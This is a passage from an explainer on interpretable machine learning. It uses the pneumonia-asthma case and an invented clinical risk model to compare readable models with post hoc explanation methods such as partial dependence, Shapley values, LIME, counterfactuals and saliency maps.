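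Each model picked out a share of the patients as likely survivors, and the researchers counted how many of those patients had died. For shares between 10 and 60 percent, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The models differed much more in size. The smallest had ten parameters, and the neural network had about 600.

Everyone in the data had been in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption and added that it would be unethical to test it by sending patients home at random.

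One of the eight methods learned if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, discusses it in a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. He recalls that one night the program learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. At the next meeting, the team asked the doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real.

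Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. According to Caruana and colleagues, the treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than others. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Their risk was low only with hospital treatment, so the rule broke the assumption that Cooper and colleagues had needed.

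The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. The team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they could not know what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received especially aggressive care, a network might have rated them as low risk, and they might have been sent home. The team chose logistic regression for use on patients because, although it had learned the same asthma pattern, they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

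Caruana and colleagues later reanalyzed the data with an additive model that included some pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again. The curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. These patterns had gone unnoticed in the original project and may have the same cause. The heart-rate curve looked odd, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because the database recorded normal values as 0.

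This is good evidence that reading a model can reveal a dangerous pattern that accuracy tests miss. But the treatment explanation rests on the doctors' judgement, since none of the 46 inputs records what care a patient received. Nobody showed that the neural networks had learned the rule, either. Reading the model exposed the problem because the rule sounded wrong. The project's rule-based models contained between 90 and 427 rules, and a false rule that sounded sensible could easily have gone unnoticed.

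Whether the asthma term needs correcting depends on how people will use the model. Caruana points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) that the original model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under ordinary care. Correcting it for use in treatment would probably make it look less accurate on the hospital records, because the asthma patients in those records did survive. A hospital that chose between the two versions by accuracy alone would then probably pick the original, which is dangerous to use for treatment decisions.

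### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that developers should stop building opaque models for high-stakes decisions and then explaining them. She reasons that if an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, one could discard the model and use the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the reader can't tell which ones.

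This objection is strong against any summary that stands in for the whole model, but weaker against narrower explanations. For example, it is exactly true that the 60-year-old patient with low blood pressure and asthma would have triggered an alert without the asthma, even though nobody could rebuild the model from that fact.

Her other objections are practical. COMPAS, the program that estimates the risk of reoffending, uses more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it properly.

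Rudin also thinks opaque models are usually unnecessary. A list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. She suggests a rule against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. A milder version would require organisations to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

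Her explanation for why accurate readable models exist does not assume that the world is simple. It relies on the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the data about equally well:

Rashomon set = all models whose error ≤ the lowest possible error + ε

Here ε (epsilon) is a small margin that the analyst chooses. The name "Rashomon" comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman applied the name to models in 2001.

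Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains how chance makes this set larger. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so no model can predict every death. Complicated models tend to fit chance patterns in the training data and do worse on new patients, so analysts move towards simpler kinds of model, many of which perform about equally well. If the set is large, and simple models can closely imitate complicated ones, some of the models in it will be simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves this under stated assumptions.

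The invented model shows how hard it can be to tell from data which rule is right. "Alert if blood pressure is low" differs from the full rule for only five patients in a thousand. At a predicted risk of 17 percent, fewer than one of those five would die on average, so even a test on several thousand patients could hardly establish which rule is more accurate, though the choice determines whether those five trigger an alert.

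An analyst can look for signs of a large Rashomon set before searching for a simple model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several different kinds of algorithm and checking whether they perform similarly. Cooper and colleagues' eight pneumonia models did, and so did the models in a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, which asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Readable models in the competition did just as well as opaque ones, and one of them won a prize. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), the organisers had thought that no model could be both readable and accurate.

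Breiman believed that accuracy usually required complexity. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the same company, told him in 2001 that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights, but Breiman considered this an exception. Rudin thinks Breiman was comparing complex models with straight-line models and the decision trees of the 1980s. Optimised trees and additive models are much more powerful, but most were impractical on the computers of the time.

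### What readable models cost in accuracy

Even after a proof that a good readable model exists, someone still has to find it, and a small loss of accuracy can affect many people. Pneumonia caused more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987. If a model had selected 30 percent of those patients for treatment at home, one percentage point of extra error among them would have meant 2,700 more deaths. In a later study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper and his colleagues argued for seeking the highest possible predictive performance.

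Recent comparisons suggest that for data in tables the loss is often close to zero. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. An additive model had the highest average AUC, 0.9188, and two widely used opaque methods scored 0.9174 and 0.9168. The paper's own, more compact models scored 0.9105 and 0.9048. In this test, using additive models did not reduce average AUC, but making a model small enough to take in quickly lowered it somewhat.

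Averages can hide large losses on particular problems, especially with the simplest models. *XNNTab* (2025) tested readable and opaque models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that counts every category equally. On one dataset, the best opaque model scored 0.942, the paper's own readable neural network 0.878, a decision tree 0.844 and logistic regression only 0.476. On another, the readable network scored 0.634 against 0.638 for the best opaque model, while logistic regression scored 0.224. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) likewise reports that a network with a readable curve for each input performed about as well as its opaque counterpart.

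Researchers introducing a new method have a reason to show it at its best. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that this can unintentionally bias such comparisons. The additive model's result on the 40 datasets is more convincing because the model beat the method the researchers were proposing.

Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and did not test any opaque ones. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was reliably the best, and they could not predict from a dataset's characteristics which methods would do well. A developer who has tried only logistic regression therefore has little basis for claiming that a problem needs an opaque model. Trying the alternatives takes time, and the methods that aim for very small models took much longer to train.

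Some researchers doubt that a readable form guarantees understanding. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but readable models were not inherently easier to explain. One possible reason is size. Caruana and colleagues built an additive model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They could explain its prediction for a single patient well by showing the terms that contributed most, but nobody could keep the whole model in mind.

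All these comparisons used tabular data. Rudin accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate for images and text. She attributes this to the lack of chance in the outcomes. A photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, so there may be fewer equally good models to choose from. On this account, the important difference is whether the outcome is certain. A model that predicts from an X-ray whether a patient will die takes an image as input, but the outcome is as uncertain as in the pneumonia tables.

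In her earlier paper, Rudin describes a partly readable network for images. It identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts from training photographs, such as a head or throat, and it was about as accurate as the opaque network its designers started from. A person can see which parts the network compared, but can't tell from the pictures why it counted two heads as alike, because it learned its own measure of similarity. A hospital that wants software to interpret X-rays or clinical notes will probably have to summarise an opaque model.

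### Partial dependence and permutation importance

An analyst who can run an opaque model can draw something like an additive model's curves without seeing inside it. One method is partial dependence. She takes the records of many patients, sets one input to the same value in all of them and leaves everything else alone. She then runs the model on the altered records and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other values gives a curve. If f is the model, v is the chosen value and there are n patients,

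PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, other inputs of patient i)

where Σ means the sum over all patients. In the invented pneumonia model, setting every patient's age to over 75 gives an average risk of 17.2 percent, and setting it to 75 or under gives 6.2. The difference is 11 points. The average risk is 29.7 percent if everyone has low blood pressure and 9.7 if nobody does, a difference of 20. It is 9 percent if everyone has asthma and 12 if nobody does, a difference of minus 3.

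The 20 points for low blood pressure are an average of 15 for younger patients and 25 for older ones, so they don't apply to any patient. An analyst could discover this by calculating the points separately for the two age groups, but would first have to suspect that age made a difference.

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when it loses the information in one input. The analyst shuffles that input among the patients, so that each patient gets somebody else's value, and runs the model again:

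importance = error after shuffling − error before shuffling

Because the model is invented, there are no real deaths to measure its error against. A simpler measure is the average distance that shuffling moves a prediction, whether up or down. Half the patients are over 75, so shuffling ages puts half of all patients in the wrong age group. Their predictions move by an average of 11 points, so the average over all patients is 5.5 points. Only a tenth of patients have low blood pressure, so shuffling changes that entry for 18 percent of patients. Their predictions move by an average of 20 points, which gives an overall average of 3.6. Shuffling asthma also changes the entry for 18 percent of patients, but their predictions move by only 3 points, which gives an overall average of 0.54.

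Standard permutation importance needs a measure of error, commonly the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. The last column of the table shows how much shuffling would increase this error, in squared percentage points, if the invented model's risks were exactly right.

| Input | Change in average risk from no to yes | Average movement after shuffling | Increase in squared error after shuffling |
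|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75 | +11 | 5.5 | 65 |
| Low blood pressure | +20 | 3.6 | 76.5 |
| Asthma | −3 | 0.54 | 1.6 |

Partial dependence ranks blood pressure first, while the average movement ranks age first. Neither is wrong, because they measure different things. Partial dependence measures how much the predicted risk would change, on average, if an input changed. The average movement measures how much the predictions for this hospital's patients depend on having the right value for that input. The rankings differ because low blood pressure has a large effect but is rare, while age has a smaller effect but divides the patients in half. Squared error ranks blood pressure first again because squaring gives extra weight to large movements.

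An analyst who reports that age is the most important input has to say how she measured importance. Caruana and colleagues list several ways to measure the importance of a term in an additive model, including how much the AUC falls without the term and the largest contribution it makes for any patient. They conclude that no single measure is correct and prefer to combine them.

Asthma comes last on every measure in the table, although it is the input that most needs a doctor's attention. A developer who checked only the top of an importance ranking would miss it. Partial dependence would reveal the problem if she looked at every input, because asthma's effect is small but has a surprising minus sign.

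Importance rankings can also hide inputs that matter mainly for small groups of patients. Many software tools produce a ranking by scoring each input's contribution to each prediction, often with Shapley values, and averaging the sizes of those scores. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) found that an input can have a low average even if it matters a great deal for a few people. They showed seven experienced users several rankings of the same model, based on different statistics such as the range of the scores. The users became less certain that they understood the model, which was reasonable because the usual ranking had left out so much. They also worried about how long comparing rankings would take in their daily work.

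### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a readable model that imitates an opaque one. The analyst runs the opaque model on many patients, records its outputs and trains a simple model to predict them. In symbols, she looks for the readable model g that minimises

(1/n) × Σ difference between f(patient i) and g(patient i)

The surrogate is trained on the opaque model's outputs rather than on what happened to the patients. The more closely it matches the model, the more successful it is, even if the model is bad.

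The rule "Alert if blood pressure is low" is a surrogate for the invented model. It matches the model's alerts except for younger patients with low blood pressure and asthma, but it leaves out asthma. If the hospital had bought an opaque model and relied on this surrogate to understand it, nobody would have had a reason to ask about asthma.

A more detailed surrogate does not necessarily solve the problem. The additive formula that comes closest to the invented model's risks is

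risk = 4.5 + (11 × A) + (20 × B) − (3 × S)

where A, B and S again stand for being over 75, low blood pressure and asthma. This formula includes all three inputs and accounts for about 97 percent of the variation in predicted risk. But it gives younger patients with low blood pressure and asthma a risk of 21.5 percent instead of 17, and so predicts an alert that the model does not send. It fails the same group as the one-line rule, because it has no term for age and blood pressure together.

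A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while relying on inputs that the model never uses. Suppose ambulance crews put a drip in every patient with low blood pressure and in nobody else. The rule "alert if the patient has a drip" would then match the model as well as the rule about blood pressure, even if the model had no information about drips.

Rudin makes this objection to a well-known analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear and that race is correlated with both age and criminal history, so ProPublica's model could have given weight to race even if COMPAS does not. Her reply concerns how COMPAS calculates its scores. Whether those scores treat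 Black and white defendants fairly is a separate question that requires comparing outcomes.

### Correlated inputs

The calculations for the invented model assume that age, blood pressure and asthma are independent. Medical inputs are rarely independent, and correlation affects each method differently.

Partial dependence can average over patients who could not exist. Suppose that a tenth of all patients still had low blood pressure, but all of them were over 75. The partial dependence for blood pressure would remain 20 points, because the calculation still gives low blood pressure to the younger half of the patients. Yet low blood pressure would add 25 points for every real patient who had it. If the model were learned from data, its outputs for the imaginary younger patients would be guesses, because the training data would contain nobody like them.

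For example, one of the 46 inputs in the Pittsburgh data counted how many of ten listed diseases a patient had, and asthma was on the list. Switching asthma from no to yes while leaving the count at zero would describe an impossible patient who had asthma but none of the ten diseases.

Permutation importance can make an input look unimportant because another input carries the same information. Suppose the hospital also recorded whether each patient was retired, and the retired patients were exactly those over 75. A model might divide the weight for age equally between the two inputs. Its predictions for real patients would stay the same, but shuffling age alone would move them by 2.75 points instead of 5.5. Age would drop below blood pressure in the ranking. If the developer removed age and retrained the model, the model would lose no accuracy, because it could use retirement instead.

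Shuffling age and retirement together would restore the 5.5 points. This works if the analyst knows which inputs belong together, which is hard to know when there are thousands. The developers whom Okeson and colleagues interviewed asked for better ways to handle correlated inputs and to measure the combined influence of related ones.

Readable models have a version of this problem. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input can change the curves for the inputs that remain. Their pneumonia model splits the effect of asthma between the asthma curve and the curve for the number of diseases, so a doctor who looked only at the asthma curve would see only part of the effect. A curve correctly describes what the model does with an input, but it can't establish what causes a patient's death.

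### Where global explanations help

In a preliminary study, Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers, all of whom used global importance rankings. The developers used the rankings to check whether a model relied on sensible inputs, to decide which inputs to examine more closely and to describe the model to colleagues. Rankings suit these uses because even a misleading one can still direct attention to something worth checking. A developer could also compare partial dependence curves before and after retraining to find out why the alerts have changed. A regulator could use the same curves to look for an unexpected effect of age or postcode, and then compare error rates between groups.

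David Sontag, who teaches machine learning for healthcare at MIT, describes the value and limits of such checks in his lecture *Interpretability*. In 2018 he submitted a paper on predicting death from multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. One method had done surprisingly well, so he looked at a decision tree and found an unexpected laboratory measurement at the top. He and a clinician discussed it and concluded that it was reasonable. Three months later, his students repeated the work on a new release of the data, and the measurement was no longer a leading predictor. The original model had relied on whether the measurement was missing, which happened to correlate with who died. The tree had helped Sontag find the right input to investigate, but he and the clinician stopped too early because they had a plausible medical explanation.

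Global explanations are much less useful to someone asking about one case. The daughter of the 60-year-old patient could learn that asthma lowers the predicted risk by 3 points on average and is the least important of the three inputs. Both statements are true of the model, but she could not learn from them that her father would have triggered an alert without the asthma entry.

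## Explain one decision: local attributions and counterfactuals

The daughter needed a local explanation of her father's score. Suppose another patient, a woman of 80 with low blood pressure and asthma, arrives on the same ward. The invented model estimates her risk of death at 37 percent, which triggers an alert, and her doctor asks why.

Anyone who can read the rule can answer immediately. The rule starts at 5, adds 10 for her age, 15 for her blood pressure and 10 more because she has both, and subtracts 3 for asthma. If a vendor hides the rule inside its software, analysts need a post hoc method. Many of these methods produce attributions, numbers that indicate how much each input contributed to the output. The extra 10 points are difficult to attribute because they come from age and blood pressure together, and a method that gives each input a single number has to assign them to age,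 blood pressure or both.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a fair way to divide a game's winnings among players who had cooperated. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built on earlier attempts to apply his method to models and introduced SHAP, which is now very widely used. The model's inputs take the place of the players, and the method divides among them the gap between the patient's predicted risk and a baseline, usually the model's average prediction.

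They begin as if they knew nothing about the patient, so their best guess is the hospital's average risk of 11.7 percent. Then they reveal facts about her one at a time and record how far each one moves the average. They calculate each average as for partial dependence, by copying the facts revealed so far into every patient's record and running the model.

| Facts known about the patient | Average risk |
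|---|---|
| None | 11.7% |
| Over 75 | 17.2% |
| Low blood pressure | 29.7% |
| Asthma | 9.0% |
| Over 75, low blood pressure | 39.7% |
| Over 75, asthma | 14.5% |
| Low blood pressure, asthma | 27.0% |
| All three | 37.0% |

The order makes a difference. If the analysts reveal age before blood pressure, it adds 5.5 points, taking the average from 11.7 to 17.2. If they already know about the low blood pressure, age adds 10 points, from 29.7 to 39.7. Three facts can come in six orders, and age comes before blood pressure in half of them. The Shapley value is the average over all six:

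age = (3 × 5.5 + 3 × 10) / 6 = 7.75

blood pressure = (3 × 18 + 3 × 22.5) / 6 = 20.25

asthma = −2.7 in every order

These add up to 25.3, which is exactly the gap between 11.7 and 37. The general formula for input i, when there are n inputs, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of facts the analysts already know, |S| is the number of facts in it, and v(S) is the average risk given those facts, as in the table. The sum runs over every set that leaves out input i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly those facts come before i. The number of sets doubles with every extra input, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

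Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions: the attributions add up to the prediction, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The proof determines how to divide the gap between a starting value and the prediction only after analysts have chosen the starting value and decided what it means not to know an input, so it does not show that each prediction has one correct explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that different ways of applying the method give very different results, and they think this makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

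### Compared with whom?

Suppose the analysts start from a patient with none of the three traits, whose risk is 5 percent. Age now adds 10 points if it comes before blood pressure and 20 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 15. Blood pressure adds 15 or 25, so its value is 20, and asthma subtracts 3. The values for age and blood pressure each include half of the extra 10 points added when a patient has both traits. Age has almost doubled in importance, although neither the patient nor the model has changed.

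Merrick and Taly (2019) explain why in *The Explanation Game*, where they prove that Shapley values measured from a population in this way are the average of the values measured from each of its members. Half of the hospital's patients are over 75, and the woman's age contributes nothing when she is compared with any of them. It contributes 15 points when she is compared with a younger patient whose blood pressure is normal, and 20 when that patient's blood pressure is low. The average over all the patients is 7.75 points.

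| The patient compared with | Starting risk | Over 75 | Low blood pressure | Asthma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 11.7% | +7.75 | +20.25 | −2.7 |
| All patients who trigger no alert | 9.7% | +7.6 | +22.4 | −2.7 |
| A patient with none of the three traits | 5% | +15 | +20 | −3 |
| A patient over 75 with neither condition | 15% | 0 | +25 | −3 |
| A patient of 60 with low blood pressure and asthma | 17% | +20 | 0 | 0 |

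Every row is arithmetically correct and ends at 37 percent. Merrick and Taly therefore want the person asking to choose the comparison deliberately. In one of their cases, a model trained on data from the lender Lending Club rejected a high-income borrower. When she was compared with all applicants, her credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When she was compared with applicants the model accepted, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, out of a total gap of about 0.23. She presumably wanted to know what separated her from the people who got loans, but the usual calculation would have indicated that these three inputs did not matter.

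An average over many comparisons can also hide effects that cancel out. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction that people would rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. The time of day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, but it was the largest influence in more than 60 percent of the individual comparisons, raising the prediction in some and lowering it in others. In a random sample of 100 comparisons, the average was −10, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −36 to 15. Software that prints a single number for each input shows neither the opposing effects nor the uncertainty in the average.

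Attributions also depend on which output is being explained. The calculations so far explain the risk, but the ward received an alert. If an alert counts as 1 and no alert as 0, and the comparison is with a patient who has none of the three traits, low blood pressure gets 5/6, age gets 1/3 and asthma gets −1/6. Blood pressure now counts for two and a half times as much as age, whereas for the risk it was 20 against 15. The gap is wider because low blood pressure can bring a patient to the threshold without age, but age can't do so without low blood pressure.

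### When an unused input gets the credit

The analysts averaged over unknown facts by filling them in from the records of all patients. They could instead have used only patients who share the facts already known. Both methods give the same result here because the three traits are independent, but their results can differ greatly when inputs are correlated.

In the earlier example, all patients with low blood pressure get a drip, and nobody else does. The hospital records the drip, but the model ignores it. If the analysts fill in unknown facts only from matching patients, knowing about the drip is as informative as knowing the blood pressure, so the two share the credit. Each gets 9.75 points and age gets 8.5, so the drip outranks age even though the model does not use it. If the analysts fill in from all patients, the drip gets nothing and blood pressure keeps its 20.25 points.

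This happens with real data too. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a model for predicting death that did not use body mass index. The version based on matching patients still gave body mass index high importance because it was correlated with inputs the model used, such as arm circumference and blood pressure. Merrick and Taly show how this could hide discrimination. They imagine a removals company whose model hires every man and no women. All the good lifters who apply are men, and for a man who lifts well, the same version gives his sex and his lifting ability equal credit.

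Like partial dependence, the version that fills in values from all patients has the fault of including patients who could not exist. It is still the better choice for someone who wants to know what the model used. A medical researcher who wants to know which facts carry information about the risk might reasonably prefer the other version.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a surrogate that only has to match the opaque model near one patient. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed the following steps. The software makes many altered copies of the case, runs the opaque model on each copy, gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original, and fits a simple formula to the results, usually one that just adds up a weight for each input. It looks for the simple model g that minimises

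Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the opaque model, z is an altered copy and Ω (omega) is a penalty for complexity. The weight π(z) depends on the distance D between the copy and the original:

π(z) = e^(−D² / σ²)

The analysts choose σ (sigma), the width of the neighbourhood. If σ is large, all copies count almost equally, and if it is small, the nearest copies count much more than the rest.

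The invented model allows only eight kinds of patient, so there is no need to sample. If all eight count equally, the best fit is

risk = 2.5 + (15 × A) + (20 × B) − (3 × S)

where A, B and S again stand for being over 75, low blood pressure and asthma. This gives the woman of 80 a risk of 34.5 percent instead of 37. It has the same gap as the earlier additive surrogate, and it is wrong by exactly 2.5 points for each of the eight kinds of patient.

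At the other extreme, the analysts can fit the formula only to the patient herself and the three copies that differ from her in one respect. Their risks are 17 percent if she were 75 or younger, 12 with normal blood pressure and 40 without asthma. The fit is then

risk = −5 + (20 × A) + (25 × B) − (3 × S)

It is exactly right for all four, but it gives a patient with none of the traits a risk of minus 5 percent. The weights for age and blood pressure have risen to 20 and 25 because each now includes the full extra 10 points. The weights correctly show how her score would change if one fact about her changed, but they can't be shares of her risk, since they add up to 42.

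An intermediate width gives intermediate weights. If D² is the number of changed inputs and the width σ is 1, a copy with one change counts 0.37 times as much as the original, and a copy with three changes counts 0.05 times as much. Age then gets a weight of 17.3 and blood pressure 22.3. The analysts can't determine which width to use from the model or the patient's record.

In this example the width affects only the size of the weights, but in a model with curves it can also reverse their sign. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) show this in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* by fitting straight lines to the same point on a wavy curve, using wider and narrower ranges. Some of the lines rise and others fall. They compare the problem to telling a driver which way is north, which is enough for a short trip but not for a longer one, where the road may double back.

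LIME also limits how many inputs appear in the explanation, to keep it readable. If the analysts allowed only two, this patient's explanation would list blood pressure and age and leave out asthma. When a model has more inputs than this one, the software must use a random sample of copies, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues note that analysts can at least measure how well the simple formula fits the neighbourhood and report this with the explanation. A doctor who saw the 2.5-point error would know that something was missing, but not what it was.

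Giving all eight patients equal weight produced 15, 20 and −3, the same as the Shapley values measured from a patient with none of the traits. Lundberg and Lee show that, with the right weighting, a LIME fit gives Shapley values for any model. For three inputs, that weighting makes the formula match the model exactly for the patient and for the starting point, and counts the six combinations in between equally. LIME usually uses a different weighting, so its numbers need not add up to the prediction.

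### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a bank that refused an applicant a loan because her income was £30,000 and would have granted it if her income had been £45,000. They recommend these explanations because people can understand and use them without knowing how the model works.

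For the 80-year-old woman, changing either of two inputs alone would have cancelled the alert. With normal blood pressure her risk would have been 12 percent, and at 75 or younger it would have been 17 percent. Removing the asthma would have raised her risk to 40 percent. Unlike an attribution, these counterfactuals don't require deciding how to divide the extra 10 points, and they are exactly true of the model.

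A computer can find them by trying all the combinations here, but usually it has to search. Wachter and colleagues look for an altered case x′ that is close to the original case x and has a score near a chosen target. Their method minimises

λ × [f(x′) − target]² + d(x, x′)

where d is the distance between the two cases. The software raises λ (lambda) until the score is close enough to the target. For the distance, they suggest adding up the changes to all the inputs after dividing each by how much that input typically varies:

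d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of an input is the typical distance between a patient's value and the middle value. Dividing a change by the MAD makes it count for less when the input varies a lot between patients. Measuring changes this way also tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs.

The choice of distance can determine the explanation. Counting changes would leave the patient's two counterfactuals tied. The suggested formula doesn't work for her because it divides by the MAD, which is zero for blood pressure, since nine patients in ten have a normal reading. Dividing by the standard deviation instead gives a distance of 2 for age and 3.3 for blood pressure. The software would then report that she would have triggered no alert if she had been 75 or younger, simply because ages vary more than blood pressures in this hospital. A target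 just under 20 would also select age, since 17 is closer to it than 12. If the analysts allowed only changes that a person could make, the explanation would use blood pressure.

Wachter and colleagues saw the same thing in a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They asked what changes to each student's inputs would produce an average prediction. When they used a simple distance measure, the answer for one student was to raise the earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. After they adjusted the measure for how much each input varied, the answer was to raise the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9 and leave the grades alone. They recommend giving people several counterfactuals, and the doctor should see both of the counterfactuals for the woman of 80.

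For black students, the explanations of the law school model's predictions included a change of race, which is evidence that those predictions depended on race. For white students, the explanations included only changes to exam scores. This does not prove that race made no difference to the white students' predictions, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts that a decision depends on. Likewise, a doctor who reads only that normal blood pressure would have cancelled the alert learns nothing about whether age mattered.

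Neither counterfactual predicts what would happen if the hospital treated the patient. If doctors raise her blood pressure with fluids and a nurse enters the new reading, the model will give a risk of 12 percent and the alert will disappear. But her infection may be as dangerous as before. The model learned the 12 percent figure from patients whose blood pressure was normal when staff recorded it, many of whom were probably less ill. Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar, in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, say that a counterfactual can show what would change the model's output without showing what would change the outcome in the world. Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoid causal assumptions and treat the inputs as if each could change alone. They accept that doctors choosing a treatment might need counterfactuals from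 an accurate causal model, which is much harder to build.

A more modest use of counterfactuals is to show which entries in the record are worth checking for mistakes, here her age and blood pressure. Counterfactuals may also help people challenge a decision, depending on what else those people know about it.

### Saliency maps

An X-ray may have a million pixels, and a list of a million attributions would be useless. A saliency map instead shows the attributions as colours over the image. In the basic version, the software calculates for each pixel how much the model's score would change if that pixel alone became very slightly brighter or darker, and colours the pixels with the largest effects.

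Measuring the effect of slight changes can be misleading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model with one input x and the output 1 − e^(−5x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, entirely because of x. But at x = 1 the slope is only 0.034, so a saliency map would show x as nearly irrelevant. A method called integrated gradients adds up the slopes from a starting input to the actual one, which recovers the full 0.993. The starting input is another comparison that somebody has to choose. If it is a completely black image, for example, black pixels in the actual image cannot get any credit.

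LIME can also highlight parts of an image, by greying out patches and recording how the score changes. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which all the wolves, and none of the huskies, stood in snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of the model's predictions, including one that mislabelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the highlighted patches, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

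Snow is easy to recognise in a highlighted patch. A highlighted area over a lung shows a doctor where to look, but she still has to guess whether the model responded to a shadow, the edge of a rib or a mark left by the scanner.

### From one patient to the whole model

For the woman of 80, blood pressure contributes more than twice as much as age, although shuffling ranked age first for the hospital as a whole. These results are consistent because, as Ribeiro and colleagues warn, inputs that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. The Shapley values for every kind of patient, measured from the hospital average, show how this happens.

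| Patient | Share of patients | Age | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or under, normal blood pressure | 45% | −5.25 | −1.75 |
| Over 75, normal blood pressure | 45% | +5.25 | −2.25 |
| 75 or under, low blood pressure | 5% | −7.75 | +15.75 |
| Over 75, low blood pressure | 5% | +7.75 | +20.25 |

Blood pressure matters more than age for the tenth of patients who have low blood pressure, and age matters more for the rest. In all four rows, asthma contributes −2.7 for patients who have it and +0.3 for those who don't.

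A local Shapley value describes one case, so global Shapley values need a separate definition, as *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) points out. Many ranking tools average the absolute values of the local ones. For the invented model, this gives 5.5 for age, 3.6 for blood pressure and 0.54 for asthma, the same figures that shuffling gave. They match exactly because the example is very simple.

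Averaging loses a lot of information. No patient has a blood pressure value of 3.6 or anything near it. The averages also don't show the direction of each effect, so a reader can't tell from 0.54 that asthma lowers the predicted risk. Keeping the signs would not help, because values measured from the average sum to zero for every input.

Adding up local explanations works properly when an input has the same effect on everyone. Asthma does in this model, so an analyst can understand its role fully from the explanations for one patient with asthma and one without. The same is true of every input in an additive model without terms for pairs, but not of age and blood pressure here, because the contribution of each depends on the other. Imrie and colleagues note more generally that importance scores for separate inputs do not reveal when inputs act jointly.

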